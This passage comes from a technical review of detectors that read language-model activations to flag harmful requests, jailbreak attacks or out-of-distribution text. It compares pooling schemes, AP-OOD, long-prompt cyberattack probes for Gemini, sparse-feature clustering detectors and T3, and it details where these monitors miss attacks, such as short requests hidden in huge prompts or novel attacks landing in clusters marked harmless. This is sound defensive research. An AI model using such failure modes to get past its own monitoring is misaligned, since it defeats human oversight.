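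| Highest moving average | ½, ¼, ⅛, … going back from one position | The position |
| Maximum | 1 for the highest-scoring token | The token |
| Attention | Softmax over all tokens | All the weights |
| Rolling attention | Softmax within one window, 0 outside it | The window and the weights |

In the first two rows the weights depend only on position, and from the third row on they depend on content.

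The attention probe described earlier had one query q and one direction v. Kramár and colleagues use a larger version. They first pass every hidden state xⱼ through a small neural network to get yⱼ, and then use several heads, each with its own qₕ and vₕ:

s = Σₕ Σⱼ aₕⱼ·(vₕ·yⱼ), where aₕⱼ = exp(qₕ·yⱼ) / Σₖ exp(qₕ·yₖ).

Their MultiMax probe drops the queries and takes the highest value in each head:

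s = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ·yⱼ).

Different heads can pick different tokens. The rolling attention probe computes an attention-weighted average inside every window of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest. For one head,

s = maxₜ [ Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ)·(v·yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ) ], with j running from t − 9 to t.

An attention head can process text as it arrives by keeping two running totals, one of exp(q·yⱼ)·(v·yⱼ) and one of exp(q·yⱼ). Its output is the first divided by the second. Each new token changes all the weights, but only the two totals have to be updated, so computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

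Window averages work well when the affected tokens are next to each other. Suppose a prompt has 400 independent token scores with variance 1 and the false-positive rate is 1%, as in the earlier calculation, and the scores of ten neighbouring tokens rise by 2. Thresholding the mean catches 9% of such prompts, thresholding the highest token score catches 19%, and thresholding the highest ten-token window average catches about 99%. The average of ten scores has a standard deviation of 1/√10, so the average of the window that covers the shifted tokens rises by 2√10 = 6.3 standard deviations. If the ten tokens are scattered through the prompt, most windows contain one of them or none, and the advantage disappears.

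### AP-OOD: attention inside a Mahalanobis distance

Probes like these need labelled unsafe examples to train q and v, but Hofmann and colleagues' method, AP-OOD, learns its attention from normal text alone.

They motivate it with a two-token example. Every normal text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while every outlier has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). The noise around each point has a standard deviation of 0.1. The average of the two tokens has the same distribution for normal texts and outliers, centred on (0, 0), so any score computed from it has an AUROC of 0.5.

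Attention can distinguish the normal texts from the outliers. With the query w = (1, 1), and ignoring the noise, the two tokens of a normal text have dot products of 2 and −2 with w. Softmax gives them weights of 0.98 and 0.02, so the weighted average of the dot products is 1.93. Both tokens of an outlier have a dot product of 0, so their weighted average is 0.

When Hofmann and colleagues ran the example, they replaced the dot product with a distance-based similarity, which works better in few dimensions. Training on normal texts moved w to one of the two normal clusters, and the score then separated the outliers perfectly.

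Averaging the two features separately discards evidence in this example, but recovering it doesn't require weights that adapt to the input. Multiplying each token's two features together before averaging gives about 1 for a normal text and −1 for an outlier. Covariance pooling, one of the methods in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), also uses how features vary together across tokens.

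AP-OOD starts from the Mahalanobis distance of the mean-pooled vector x̄ and splits it into directions:

d² = (x̄ − μ)ᵀS⁻¹(x̄ − μ) = Σⱼ (wⱼ·x̄ − wⱼ·μ)².

The wⱼ can be the principal directions of the covariance S, each divided by the standard deviation along it, or any other vectors for which the matrices wⱼwⱼᵀ add up to S⁻¹.

The next step is to use each wⱼ as a query as well. Instead of one average x̄ for the whole sum, every direction gets its own:

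x̄ⱼ = Σᵢ aⱼᵢxᵢ, where aⱼᵢ = exp(β·wⱼ·xᵢ) / Σₖ exp(β·wⱼ·xₖ).

The constant β, called the inverse temperature, controls how strongly the weights favour tokens that point along wⱼ. The reference point changes too. μⱼ is the attention-weighted average, under the same query, of all the tokens in all the normal training texts. The distance becomes

d² = Σⱼ (wⱼ·x̄ⱼ − wⱼ·μⱼ)²,

with one term for each of M heads. In the two-token example with the single query (1, 1), a normal text has a distance near 0 and an outlier has one near 1.93² = 3.7.

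Training chooses the wⱼ by minimising

(average of d² over normal texts) − Σⱼ log‖wⱼ‖².

The first term makes normal texts score low. On its own, it would shrink every wⱼ to zero, so the second term penalises short vectors. For example, suppose β = 0 and w = c·u, where u has length 1 and normal averages have variance σ² along u. The loss for that head is then c²σ² − log c², which is lowest at c² = 1/σ². Training therefore divides the projection onto u by its standard deviation, as the Mahalanobis distance does.

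Each head can also have several queries, with one softmax over all token-query pairs. In most experiments, Hofmann and colleagues set the number of heads times the number of queries per head equal to the number of dimensions, which gives AP-OOD as many parameters as the covariance matrix has entries.

### What happens at β = 0

When β is zero, every token gets the same weight, so x̄ⱼ is the ordinary mean for every head. If all texts also have the same length, μⱼ is the ordinary mean of the training vectors. d² is then a Mahalanobis distance on mean-pooled vectors, provided each head has one query and there are as many heads as dimensions. Hofmann and colleagues prove this reduction, so AP-OOD generalises the older score.

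The reduction applies to the formula, but training at β = 0 can still give a matrix quite different from the S⁻¹ of the data. At its best length, a head has a loss of 1 + log σ², so every head does best along the direction in which normal texts vary least. The loss has no term that makes the heads differ, so they can all learn that same direction.

AP-OOD's mean-pooling control (β = 0) probably makes mean pooling look worse than it is. On the summarisation task below, the control missed 58.6% of outliers, compared with 4.0% for AP-OOD at β = 0.25. The ordinary Mahalanobis distance also uses mean pooling but missed only 39.7%. The control had 256 heads with four queries each, and at β = 0 the four queries affect the distance only through their average. They can therefore grow in opposite directions and lower the loss without limit while measuring nothing.

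### Adding auxiliary outliers

If some outliers are available, AP-OOD treats e^(−d²) as the probability that a text is normal and trains with the usual logarithmic loss. A normal text contributes d², and an auxiliary outlier contributes

−λ·log(1 − e^(−d²)),

where λ sets how much the outliers count. This term grows without bound as an outlier's distance approaches zero. It takes over the task of preventing the wⱼ from shrinking to nothing, so the supervised loss leaves out the log‖wⱼ‖² term.

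### Results on summaries and translations

The main test uses PEGASUS, the summarising model fine-tuned on BBC news from XSUM, a standard collection. Hofmann and colleagues trained AP-OOD on the hidden states of 100,000 BBC articles and left PEGASUS unchanged. These are the percentages of outliers missed at a 5% false-positive rate (FPR95 with normal text as the positive class), with all scores computed from the input article:

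| Text to catch | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour | Deep SVDD | AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 92.16 | 99.39 | 74.20 | 12.88 |
| Articles from 38 publications | 64.02 | 88.49 | 36.05 | 5.78 |
| Reddit stories | 2.43 | 51.26 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Chat dialogues | 0.17 | 3.09 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| Average | 39.69 | 60.56 | 27.84 | 4.67 |

Deep SVDD trains a mapping that brings normal examples close to a central point. It uses mean-pooled vectors, so its improvement over the Mahalanobis distance comes from training, not attention. AP-OOD improves on Deep SVDD mostly on news from other publishers, where there was the most room for improvement. But when the detectors read the generated summary instead, AP-OOD missed 28.2% of the articles from 38 publications, compared with 20.7% for Deep SVDD.

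The mean-pooled vectors still contained the evidence needed to distinguish BBC from CNN articles, although the two-token example suggests that averaging had erased it. Logistic regression, which uses one fixed direction on those vectors, was trained to separate BBC articles from 10,000 general web pages. It missed only 1.8% of CNN and Daily Mail articles and 0.97% of outliers on average. The Mahalanobis distance was fitted to normal text alone, which didn't show which directions mattered. AP-OOD trained with the same web pages missed 0.11% of outliers on average. Attention's lead over averaging was large without auxiliary outliers but less than one percentage point with them.

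The best value of β also suggests that the signal was spread over many tokens. Raising β concentrates the weight on fewer tokens, and as β rose from 0.25 to 2, the average share of outliers missed rose from 4.0% to 18.2%. On CNN and Daily Mail it rose from 11% to 63%. Very even weights did badly too, with 25.4% missed on average at β = 0.03. Hofmann and colleagues looked at which tokens received the most weight in a few outlier summaries and found it hard to attribute the anomaly to any small set of tokens.

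The version of AP-OOD trained without auxiliary outliers still used outliers to choose its settings. Hofmann and colleagues picked β and the numbers of heads and queries by testing each candidate on held-out web pages. An operator with no outliers would have to choose these settings another way. A fairly wide range of settings works, but a single head with 1,024 queries missed 30.4% of outliers, compared with 3.6% for 512 heads with two queries each.

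Translation gave much smaller gains. The normal data were English sentences from a standard English-to-French collection, and the outliers came from eight other sources. Computed from the input, AP-OOD missed 75.3% of outliers on average, against 80.3% for the best alternative. Computed from the output, it missed 70.4%, against 77.1% for perplexity. It lost on half of the eight sources in the output test to the entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of how undecided the model is about each next token:

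| Text to catch | Entropy, % missed | AP-OOD, % missed |
|---|---|---|
| Koran | 55.0 | 80.5 |
| News discussions, development set | 76.6 | 80.4 |
| News discussions, test set | 77.6 | 81.6 |
| News articles | 85.4 | 94.2 |

A detector that flags inputs at random misses 95% of outliers at this false-positive rate, so AP-OOD did hardly better than chance on the news articles. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that a model's uncertainty is more informative in translation than in summarisation, because a source sentence has few acceptable translations, whereas many summaries can be equally good. Sentences are also short, so averaging over their tokens loses less information.

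Auxiliary outliers also helped on average in translation. Using 100,000 web sentences as outliers lowered the average share missed when scoring the input to 49.4%, but raised the share missed on medical text from 61.6% to 79.8%.

Both of these models have an encoder that reads the whole input before a decoder writes the output. Current chatbots use a single network for both. An appendix reports a test of AP-OOD on Pythia-160M, a very small model of this kind, with its training data as normal text and five specialised collections as outliers. AP-OOD's average AUROC was 0.867, against 0.776 for perplexity and 0.678 for the Mahalanobis distance. The gain was smaller at a fixed threshold, where AP-OOD missed 55.8% of outliers and perplexity missed 59.3%. On posts from the forum 4chan, AP-OOD had a higher AUROC than perplexity, 0.880 against 0.651, but at that threshold it missed 88.3% of the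 posts while perplexity missed 72.7%.

AP-OOD adds little computation. For a batch of 32 articles, it took 6.6 milliseconds, compared with 0.5 for the Mahalanobis distance. The encoder took 28 milliseconds and writing the summaries took about 35 seconds, so a detector that stops unsuitable articles before the model summarizes them can easily save more time than it uses.

### Probes for very long prompts

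Kramár and colleagues tested pooling under much harder conditions. They built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which accepts up to about a million tokens. Storing and loading hidden states for prompts of that length takes a lot of computing resources, so they trained most probes only on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, 3,175 examples in all.

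They set the thresholds on a separate validation set of short attacks and ordinary short prompts unrelated to coding. They deliberately made the test set different, using only coding requests as its ordinary short prompts. It also contained harmless questions about security, further conversations, and prompts designed to evade safeguards. In addition, it included long prompts, which appeared in neither training nor validation. The harmless ones averaged over 900,000 tokens, and the attacks combined a short harmful request with large amounts of code.

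To compare probes on one number, Kramár and colleagues took a weighted average of the error rates across these groups. Each rate of missed attacks had a weight of 5, each false-alarm rate on harmless security questions a weight of 2, and each false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic a weight of 50. The high last weight reflects how rare attacks are. They trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one with the lowest validation error. All figures are percentages:

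| Probe | False alarms, short ordinary | False alarms, long ordinary | Missed, short attacks | Missed, long attacks | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 1.05 | 0.5 | 13.69 | 99.13 | 6.18 |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.01 | 13.55 | 11.37 | 1.73 | 8.63 |
| Attention | 0.3 | 0.0 | 9.98 | 87.88 | 3.53 |
| MultiMax | 0.3 | 7.76 | 15.31 | 0.4 | 5.35 |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 1.12 | 82.14 | 9.51 | 0.0 | 38.14 |
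| Trained as attention, scored as MultiMax | 1.88 | 43.97 | 8.35 | 0.0 | 21.93 |
| Rolling attention (selected) | 0.7 | 1.23 | 8.58 | 3.03 | 2.64 |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 0.6 | 1.17 | 9.40 | 1.34 | 2.38 |

The stated weights, applied to the printed error rates, do not reproduce the reported weighted errors. For the selected probe, they give 4.2% instead of 2.64%. The individual error rates are therefore a safer basis for comparison than the weighted errors.

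The mean fails as the sparse-token calculation predicts, because a short request barely changes an average over 900,000 tokens. Ordinary attention can put more weight on the tokens that matter, but its softmax weights sum to one, so every added token reduces the share left for the others. Suppose a harmful request has 50 tokens whose q·y scores exceed those of all other tokens by 5. These tokens receive 89% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but only 0.8% in a prompt of 900,000. To receive half the weight, they need a gap of 2.9 in the shorter prompt and 9.8 in the longer one, and a probe trained on short prompts can fit them without learning such a large gap.

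A maximum has the opposite problem, since every added token is another chance of a false alarm. If 0.3% of harmless prompts with 1,000 tokens exceed the threshold and tokens are independent, about 93% of harmless prompts with 900,000 tokens will exceed it. MultiMax with 20 heads came close to this rate, while the standard version rose only from 0.3% to 7.76%. Real code is repetitive, so a long prompt presumably contains fewer independent chances of a false alarm than its length suggests. The rolling probe limits both problems because it weights each token only against the others in its window of ten, and a single odd token has to outweigh its neighbours to set off an alarm.

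Some of these failures have more to do with the threshold than the ranking. Ordinary attention missed 87.88% of long attacks but flagged none of the long harmless prompts, so its threshold was probably too high for long inputs. One passage of the paper describes too many false alarms on long prompts, which is the opposite of what the results show. The threshold for MultiMax with 20 heads was clearly too low. Separate thresholds for short and long prompts might reduce these errors, but it is hard to tell by how much without an AUROC for the long prompts.

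The linear probe may also have been weaker than it could have been. In a side experiment on the open model Gemma 2 9B, Kramár and colleagues' linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814 across a range of classification tasks, while logistic regression from earlier work had 0.944 on the same tasks. They attribute the gap to training settings tuned for larger probes. Their attention probes also pass each token through a neural network first, so they differ from the linear probe in more than pooling. The comparison between ordinary and rolling attention isolates pooling better, and the rolling probe did better in more than 99.6% of resamples of the training runs.

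The last row of the table shows that ordinary attention can handle long prompts if its training data include them. The resulting probe was competitive with the best probes trained on short prompts. However, hidden states for prompts of up to a million tokens do not fit in the memory of the training hardware, and moving them in and out made training 22 times as expensive. Changing the pooling instead gave nearly the same accuracy at a small fraction of the cost.

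An automated search reached a similar design. Kramár and colleagues gave an ordinary attention probe as a starting point to AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. After about 2,500 candidates, the best probe combined the maximum and minimum over tokens and had a weighted error of 2.53%. The search used some long prompts to rank the candidates, which gave this probe an advantage over the rolling probe.

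The ranking changed when training and test inputs came from the same source. On the Gemma tasks, attention had a median AUROC of 0.975 and MultiMax 0.969. Rolling attention's advantage therefore seems specific to the increase in length. It also did not handle other shifts well, since the selected probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns.

The Gemini and AP-OOD studies resemble the two extreme cases in the earlier calculation. The Gemini study's short request inside a huge prompt is close to the one-token case, where the mean fails. AP-OOD's news from another publisher differs slightly throughout, as in the all-token case. There, scoring the mean along one fixed direction works well once a detector has outliers from which to learn that direction.

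### Later comparisons

Several 2026 studies compare pooling methods on much shorter texts, where the simplest methods often do best. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) varied the pooling of a difference-of-means detector across 20 compliance domains, on texts of at most 512 tokens. The last token gave an average AUROC of 0.952, the mean over the response 0.932, the maximum 0.885, and the mean over all tokens 0.853. The last token already draws on the earlier ones, so a detector may gain little by pooling again. The study tested only a fixed direction, and the ranking might differ for a trained one.

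*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) tested detectors for environmental, social and governance topics. Using the last token worked best for environmental text, but taking the maximum of each feature over all tokens worked best for social and governance text. Those two tasks appeared harder, and the paper suggests that the maximum picks up a few strong signals that the other methods weaken.

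Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, scored complete responses from Qwen2.5-32B. Mean pooling had an AUROC of 0.982, the last token 0.972, rolling windows 0.971 and attention 0.965. They trained the mean and last-token probes for 200 passes over the data and the other two for one, so attention's slightly lower score is weak evidence against attention itself.

The ranking changed when the probes had to raise an alarm while the response was still being written. Each new token then adds another chance for the score to cross the threshold, as it does when the score is a maximum over tokens. Rolling windows caught 91.3% of harmful responses and raised an alarm on 1.7% of safe ones. The mean caught 90.8% but raised an alarm on 8.1% of safe responses. The last token, which ranked second on complete responses, caught 61.8% and raised an alarm on 14.5% of safe ones.

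How well attention pooling works can also depend on the features it receives. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) describes each hidden state by its angles to a fixed set of reference examples, so that a probe trained on one model can work on another. Attention pooling did worse than mean pooling on these features, especially for long responses, but the two performed similarly on ordinary hidden states.

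In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) argue that both attention and the maximum rely too heavily on a few high-scoring tokens in longer conversations. A chemist's harmless question can contain the same technical terms as a dangerous one, and a single term may trigger a false alarm. They instead average the token scores in every window of 16 tokens and take the mean of the eight highest window averages. During training, they also penalise harmless conversations whose suspicious windows have very uneven scores.

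They measured the area under the ROC curve with the false-positive rate on a logarithmic scale, which gives more importance to low false-positive rates. These are their results on chemistry conversations for three models, in percent:

| Pooling | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling attention | 70.1 | 68.0 | 72.4 |
| Windows of 16, softmax-weighted in training | 78.9 | 73.5 | 76.4 |
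| Eight highest windows | 81.0 | 75.5 | 77.6 |
| Eight highest windows, with penalty | 81.7 | 76.2 | 78.1 |

Rolling attention, the probe selected for Gemini, came last on all three models. The differences among the other rows are less certain. On Llama, the scores for the eight highest windows had a standard deviation of 2.8 points, more than their lead over the softmax-weighted windows.

The requirement for eight windows is also weaker than it seems. Windows start at every token, so one very high token score raises 16 overlapping windows, and all the top eight can contain that token. Averaging over 16 tokens reduces such a spike by a factor of 16, and this smoothing may account for much of the benefit. Non-overlapping windows would test the argument more directly.

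The method's advantage depended on the data. The conversations about chemical and biological topics averaged about 3,000 tokens. On a general collection of high-stakes conversations with about 300 tokens each, the method trailed the best of the other probes by up to 1.4 points. He and colleagues attribute this partly to the shorter texts and partly to looser definitions of what counts as high-stakes. Even on long conversations, the method still raised false alarms when experts discussed technical subjects at length, because many windows score high even though the discussion is harmless.

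## Letting the input decide which reference examples and features count

Pooling leaves one vector per prompt, which the detector must compare with a reference. A single mean is a poor reference when normal traffic falls into separate groups. Suppose a feature averages −10 for recipes and 10 for coding questions, which are equally common, with variance 1 in both. The overall mean is 0, so an input at 0 gets the lowest possible anomaly score, although normal prompts almost never fall near it. Nearest-neighbour distance avoids this mistake. With a thousand stored examples, the one closest to 0 is about 7 away, while a typical recipe usually has a neighbour within 0.01.

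As noted earlier, this distance amounts to an estimate of p₀ alone. If a ball of radius r around x contains k of the n stored examples, then in d dimensions

p₀(x) ≈ k / (n·V·rᵈ),

where V is the volume of a ball of radius 1. Taking logarithms gives log p₀(x) ≈ −d·log r + constant, so ranking inputs by the distance to their k-th neighbour is roughly the same as ranking them by rarity.

Distances carry little information when there are many dimensions. If hidden states have 4,096 independent entries, each with variance 1, the squared distance between those of two random normal inputs averages 8,192, with a standard deviation of 181. Shifting one entry by three of its own standard deviations adds only 9 on average. In the tests described earlier, nearest-neighbour distance did no better on average than the Mahalanobis distance on ordinary hidden states.

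### Sparse features and local sparsity

Chen and colleagues try to reduce the number of dimensions that matter. They pass each hidden state x through a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses x as a longer list of features, most of them zero:

z = ReLU(W·x + b), x̂ = W′·z + b′.

ReLU replaces negative entries with zero, and x̂ is an attempt to rebuild x from z. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(z₁ + z₂ + …),

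where the second term pushes features towards zero. On LLaMA3-8B the network turns 4,096 entries into 16,384 features, of which about 66 are active for an average input. Researchers use such networks in the hope that each feature stands for a recognisable concept.

Local sparsity is a stronger property. Each safe input has a neighborhood, made up of the safe inputs within some distance of it. The data are locally sparse if the number of features active in at least one input in a neighborhood is, on average across neighborhoods, much smaller than the total number of features. Nearby inputs then mostly share their active features, even though distant inputs use different ones.

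As evidence, Chen and colleagues counted how many principal directions account for 90% of the variance. For LLaMA3-8B, the count was 72 over all safe examples but only 22 in the median cluster, using only that cluster's most frequent features. With 22 independent dimensions, the squared distance in the earlier calculation would average 44 with a standard deviation of 13, and an increase of 9 would no longer be negligible.

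### FreqMask-KM and LearnedMask-LoRA

The simpler of their two detectors, FreqMask-KM, uses only safe examples and works as follows:

1. Compute the sparse features z of every safe example.
2. Sort the examples into K clusters with k-means, which places K centres so that the total squared distance from each example to its nearest centre is small.
3. Store the mean μ_c of each cluster.
4. For each feature, compute the share of all safe examples in which it is active, and keep the m features with the highest shares. This selection is the mask.
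5. To score a new input, find the cluster c whose mean is nearest, using all the features, and add up the differences over the features in the mask:

s(x) = Σⱼ |zⱼ − μ_cⱼ|.

The selected settings ranged from 50 to 200 clusters and from 25 to 400 features. Although the paper emphasises local structure, all clusters share one mask, so the input determines only which centre the detector uses.

LearnedMask-LoRA starts with the same kind of clustering but also adapts the features to each cluster. It learns a mask that keeps few features while still letting the autoencoder rebuild that cluster's hidden states well. It then adds a small correction, called a low-rank adapter, to the autoencoder's encoder and decoder. The method assigns a new input to its nearest cluster and scores it by the error in rebuilding its hidden state with that cluster's mask and adapter. An input should score high if rebuilding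 it requires features that the cluster rarely uses.

### What the sample bound guarantees

Chen and colleagues prove a bound for FreqMask-KM. It compares the fitted detector with an ideal version that has the same K and m but knows the true distribution of safe inputs. Let n be the number of safe examples, π the share of the smallest cluster, and q the largest number of masked features that vary within any one cluster. With probability at least 1 − δ, the two detectors disagree on a new safe input with probability at most

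η + L·(ρ + √(2q/(nπ))·(v + B·√(2·log(4K/δ)))).

v bounds the typical distance of a cluster's examples from its mean, B bounds the largest distance, and L limits how many safe inputs score close to the threshold. The clustering errors are η, the share of safe inputs assigned to the wrong cluster, and ρ, the resulting error in the means. If the clusters are equally large and the constants stay bounded, the sampling term shrinks like √(Kq/n), so it depends on the small number of features that vary locally rather than on all 16,384.

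The total number of features D matters only for finding the mask, which requires

n ≥ 8·log(4D/δ)/γ²,

where γ is the difference in frequency between the last feature kept and the first one dropped. For 165,000 examples, roughly the number used for fitting, and δ = 0.05, γ has to be at least 0.026. On LLaMA3-8B it is probably much smaller, since masks of 400, 800 and 1,600 features all gave the same AUROC. The failure would be harmless there, because features near the cut-off hardly ever fire.

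The clustering errors are a more serious gap, because the theorem doesn't show that η and ρ become small. The theorem also assumes that the autoencoder was trained on separate data, but in the experiments it was trained on the same pool of safe examples. Most importantly, the bound covers only safe inputs, so it shows that the detector stabilizes as data accumulate but not how many unsafe inputs it catches.

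### Results on six models

The safe data comprised about 206,000 examples per model, including instructions, mathematics and code. The 314,000 unsafe examples came from requests for harmful content, hateful language, and attacks designed to get past a model's safeguards. All detectors read the hidden state at the last token of the model's own response, so in this form they could block a response but not save the cost of writing it. These are the average AUROCs:

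| Model | FreqMask-KM | LearnedMask-LoRA | Mahalanobis | Gaussian mixture | Supervised linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.762 | 0.794 | 0.756 | 0.780 | 0.982 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.914 | 0.896 | 0.892 | 0.881 | 0.993 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 0.937 | 0.912 | 0.913 | 0.906 | 0.972 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.915 | 0.917 | 0.914 | 0.942 | 0.993 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 0.900 | 0.919 | 0.843 | 0.925 | 0.990 |
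| Gemma-4-26B | 0.856 | 0.904 | 0.901 | 0.861 | 0.983 |

FreqMask-KM beats the Mahalanobis distance on five models, by as little as 0.001 on Qwen3-8B, and loses clearly on Gemma-4-26B. The advantage disappears at a 5% false-positive rate, where recall averaged over the five larger models is 47% for FreqMask-KM, 48% for the Mahalanobis distance, 62% for LearnedMask-LoRA and 94% for the supervised probe. The probe was trained on the kinds of unsafe examples used in the test, so its advantage can shrink when the threats change.

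The unsupervised figures are also somewhat optimistic. The safe training data included the harmless portions of the test benchmarks, so the detectors had been trained on text in the same style. Chen and colleagues also chose each method's settings by AUROC, which takes unsafe examples to compute, so an operator with only safe data could not tell which settings work best. Some settings change the score a lot. On Ministral-8B, FreqMask-KM scored 0.914 with 50 clusters but between 0.767 and 0.774 with 25, 100, 200 or 500. In a test on LLaMA3-8B that used only the attacks, reading layer 25 gave 0.956 and reading layer 24 gave 0.799, with the other settings left as they were for layer 25.

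### How much of the gain is due to adaptivity

The ablations make it possible to separate the features, the reference centres and the masks. These AUROCs are averages over the five larger models. The row without a mask is the average of the best result for each model:

| Detector | Features | Reference | Mask | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | Hidden state | One mean | None | 0.893 |
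| Gaussian mixture | Hidden state | Several means | None | 0.903 |
| CVDD | Trained mapping | Nearest centre | None | 0.692 |
| CVDD on sparse features | Sparse | Nearest centre | None | 0.806 |
| FreqMask-KM without mask | Sparse | Nearest centre | None | 0.860 |
| FreqMask-KM | Sparse | Nearest centre | Shared | 0.904 |
| Local FreqMask-KM | Sparse | Nearest centre | One per cluster, by frequency | 0.790 |
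| LearnedMask-LoRA | Sparse | Nearest cluster's network | One per cluster, learned | 0.909 |

CVDD, an older method with several centres, improves from 0.692 to 0.806 when sparse features replace the mapping it trained itself. Chen and colleagues therefore credit the representation with a large share of the gain, but CVDD's own mapping evidently worked badly. The Mahalanobis distance already reaches 0.893 on the unmodified hidden states. Sparse features also did little for supervised detection, raising a linear probe's AUROC by 0 to 0.023.

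The first two rows are a better guide to the value of several reference points. Both detectors use the same hidden states, and the mixture's AUROC is 0.010 higher and its recall is 61% instead of 48%. But the detectors also differ in another way, since the mixture ignores correlations between entries while the Mahalanobis distance accounts for them. The smallest number of clusters tested in the sparse feature space was ten, which gave FreqMask-KM an average of 0.882. GPT-oss-20B did better with ten clusters (0.927) than with the 50 used in the main test. A run with a single centre would have measured the benefit of clustering directly.

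The shared mask raises the AUROC by 0.044 on average, with nearly all of the gain on GPT-oss-20B and Gemma-4-26B. On the other three models it changes the AUROC by at most 0.010. Chen and colleagues construct an example in which useless features obscure the signal, as they did for the one-class Mahalanobis distance. One feature separates safe from unsafe inputs perfectly, and the rest are weak features that fire at random in both classes. A mask that keeps only the useful feature gives an AUROC of 1, but without it the AUROC falls towards 0.5 as the number of weak features grows. This mask is the same for every input, so the improvement comes from using better features rather than from adapting to each input.

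Making the mask local lowered the AUROC from 0.904 to 0.790. A cluster's own mask drops the features that seldom fire in that cluster, and some of those may be the ones that would reveal an unsafe input. Scores from different clusters may also become harder to compare. LearnedMask-LoRA avoids this drop in AUROC. Its adapters raised the AUROC on four models but lowered it on two (from 0.919 to 0.818 on GPT-oss-20B), so Chen and colleagues switched them off for those two.

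Splitting the data has the drawback derived earlier. FreqMask-KM had an AUROC of 0.848 on LLaMA3-8B when it used a Mahalanobis distance with a separate covariance for each cluster, compared with 0.937 when it used the plain sum of differences.

Within a cluster, safe and unsafe inputs mostly activate the same masked features, which complicates the local-sparsity explanation. On every model, the median overlap between the two sets of commonly active features was at least 94%. The inputs differ in how strongly they activate these features, so knowing which features are active locally isn't enough to separate them.

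### Correcting each cluster with labelled examples

FreqMask-KM applies one threshold to all clusters, although the scale of the scores differs widely between them. On LLaMA3-8B, the threshold that flags 5% of safe inputs overall flags none in 71 of the 98 clusters with at least ten safe examples. In seven clusters, it flags more than half of the safe inputs.

The correction mentioned earlier, which restored the AUROC after harmless text from new sources had ruined it, replaces the score with

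g(x) = a_c·s(x) + b_c,

where each cluster c has its own a_c and b_c. If all clusters shared the same positive a and the same b, the ranking and therefore the AUROC would stay the same. Logistic regression on labelled examples sets the two numbers, with a penalty that pulls them towards a fit on all the clusters together. A cluster with few labels therefore stays close to the overall fit.

The method works because unsafe inputs and new harmless inputs tend to fall into different clusters. Depending on the model, two to nine clusters held half of all unsafe examples, and one to three other clusters held half of the new harmless ones. On LLaMA3-8B, one cluster held 60,372 unsafe examples and 510 safe ones, so being assigned to it is strong evidence that an input is unsafe. The distance to the cluster's centre doesn't reflect that evidence, but b_c can.

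The AUROCs above 0.96 reported earlier were for FreqMask-KM. With the same 1% of labelled data, LearnedMask-LoRA reached between 0.976 and 0.990, while the supervised probe scored between 0.953 and 0.981 on the same test. At a threshold that flags 5% of familiar safe inputs, recall for FreqMask-KM rose from at most 30% to between 68% and 98%. Adaptivity makes a large difference here because the detector can learn to interpret the same distance differently in different clusters.

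The one per cent used for calibration amounts to about 3,100 unsafe examples and 540 new harmless ones, plus half of the held-out safe data. With only about ten examples of each unusual kind, FreqMask-KM's AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.89. The calibration examples also came from the same sources as the test examples, and a new type of attack could land in a cluster that the correction has marked as harmless.

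### Trust the Typical

Ganguly and colleagues' method, T3, describes each prompt by its neighbourhood instead of by a single distance. It converts text into vectors with three sentence encoders, which are models trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. For each encoder, it computes four numbers from a set of safe reference prompts.

Two of the numbers come from balls drawn around the reference prompts, each just large enough to contain the k other reference prompts nearest its centre. The first is 1 if the new prompt falls inside any ball and 0 otherwise, and the second is the number of balls that contain it, divided by k times the number of reference prompts. The other two numbers use a ball around the new prompt that reaches to its k-th nearest neighbour among the prompts being tested. One is the share of reference prompts inside this ball, and the other indicates whether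 there are any.

T3 then takes the resulting twelve numbers for each safe prompt and fits either a Gaussian mixture or a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the data. A prompt gets a high score if its numbers are unusual compared with those of the safe prompts.

The second pair of numbers makes a prompt's score depend on the other prompts in the batch. A harmful prompt tested alongside many similar ones has a small ball that probably contains no safe reference prompts, but among ordinary requests its neighbours are distant, so its ball is large and may contain many. Results from a benchmark that scores harmful prompts together may therefore not apply to live traffic, where they are rare.

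T3's AUROC varied greatly with the kind of harmful text. DuoGuard, in the last column, is a classifier trained to recognise harmful content:

| Harmful text | T3, support vector machine | T3, mixture | DuoGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets (OffensEval) | 0.994 | 0.989 | 0.827 |
| Direct harmful requests (AdvBench) | 0.958 | 0.968 | 0.824 |
| Attacks and harmful requests (HarmBench) | 0.810 | 0.758 | 0.801 |
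| Harmful questions (BeaverTails) | 0.608 | 0.728 | 0.853 |
| Prompts with harmless look-alikes (XSTest) | 0.580 | 0.679 | 0.842 |

When set to catch 95% of the offensive tweets, T3 flagged 2.0% of safe prompts and DuoGuard flagged 75.2%. The paper's claim of a 37-fold reduction over the best competitor comes from this comparison. The commercial Perspective API flagged 51.7%, about 26 times T3's rate, but raised fewer false alarms than T3 on another collection of online comments.

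The central assumption is that unsafe prompts are atypical, because an attacker has to depart from ordinary language to exploit a model. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks from the top rows. The safe test prompts came from the same three collections of instructions as the reference set, while many of the harmful texts were tweets and comments. A detector could separate the two groups by recognising tweets. On BeaverTails, where the harmful questions look more like normal requests, T3 did much worse than the trained classifier.

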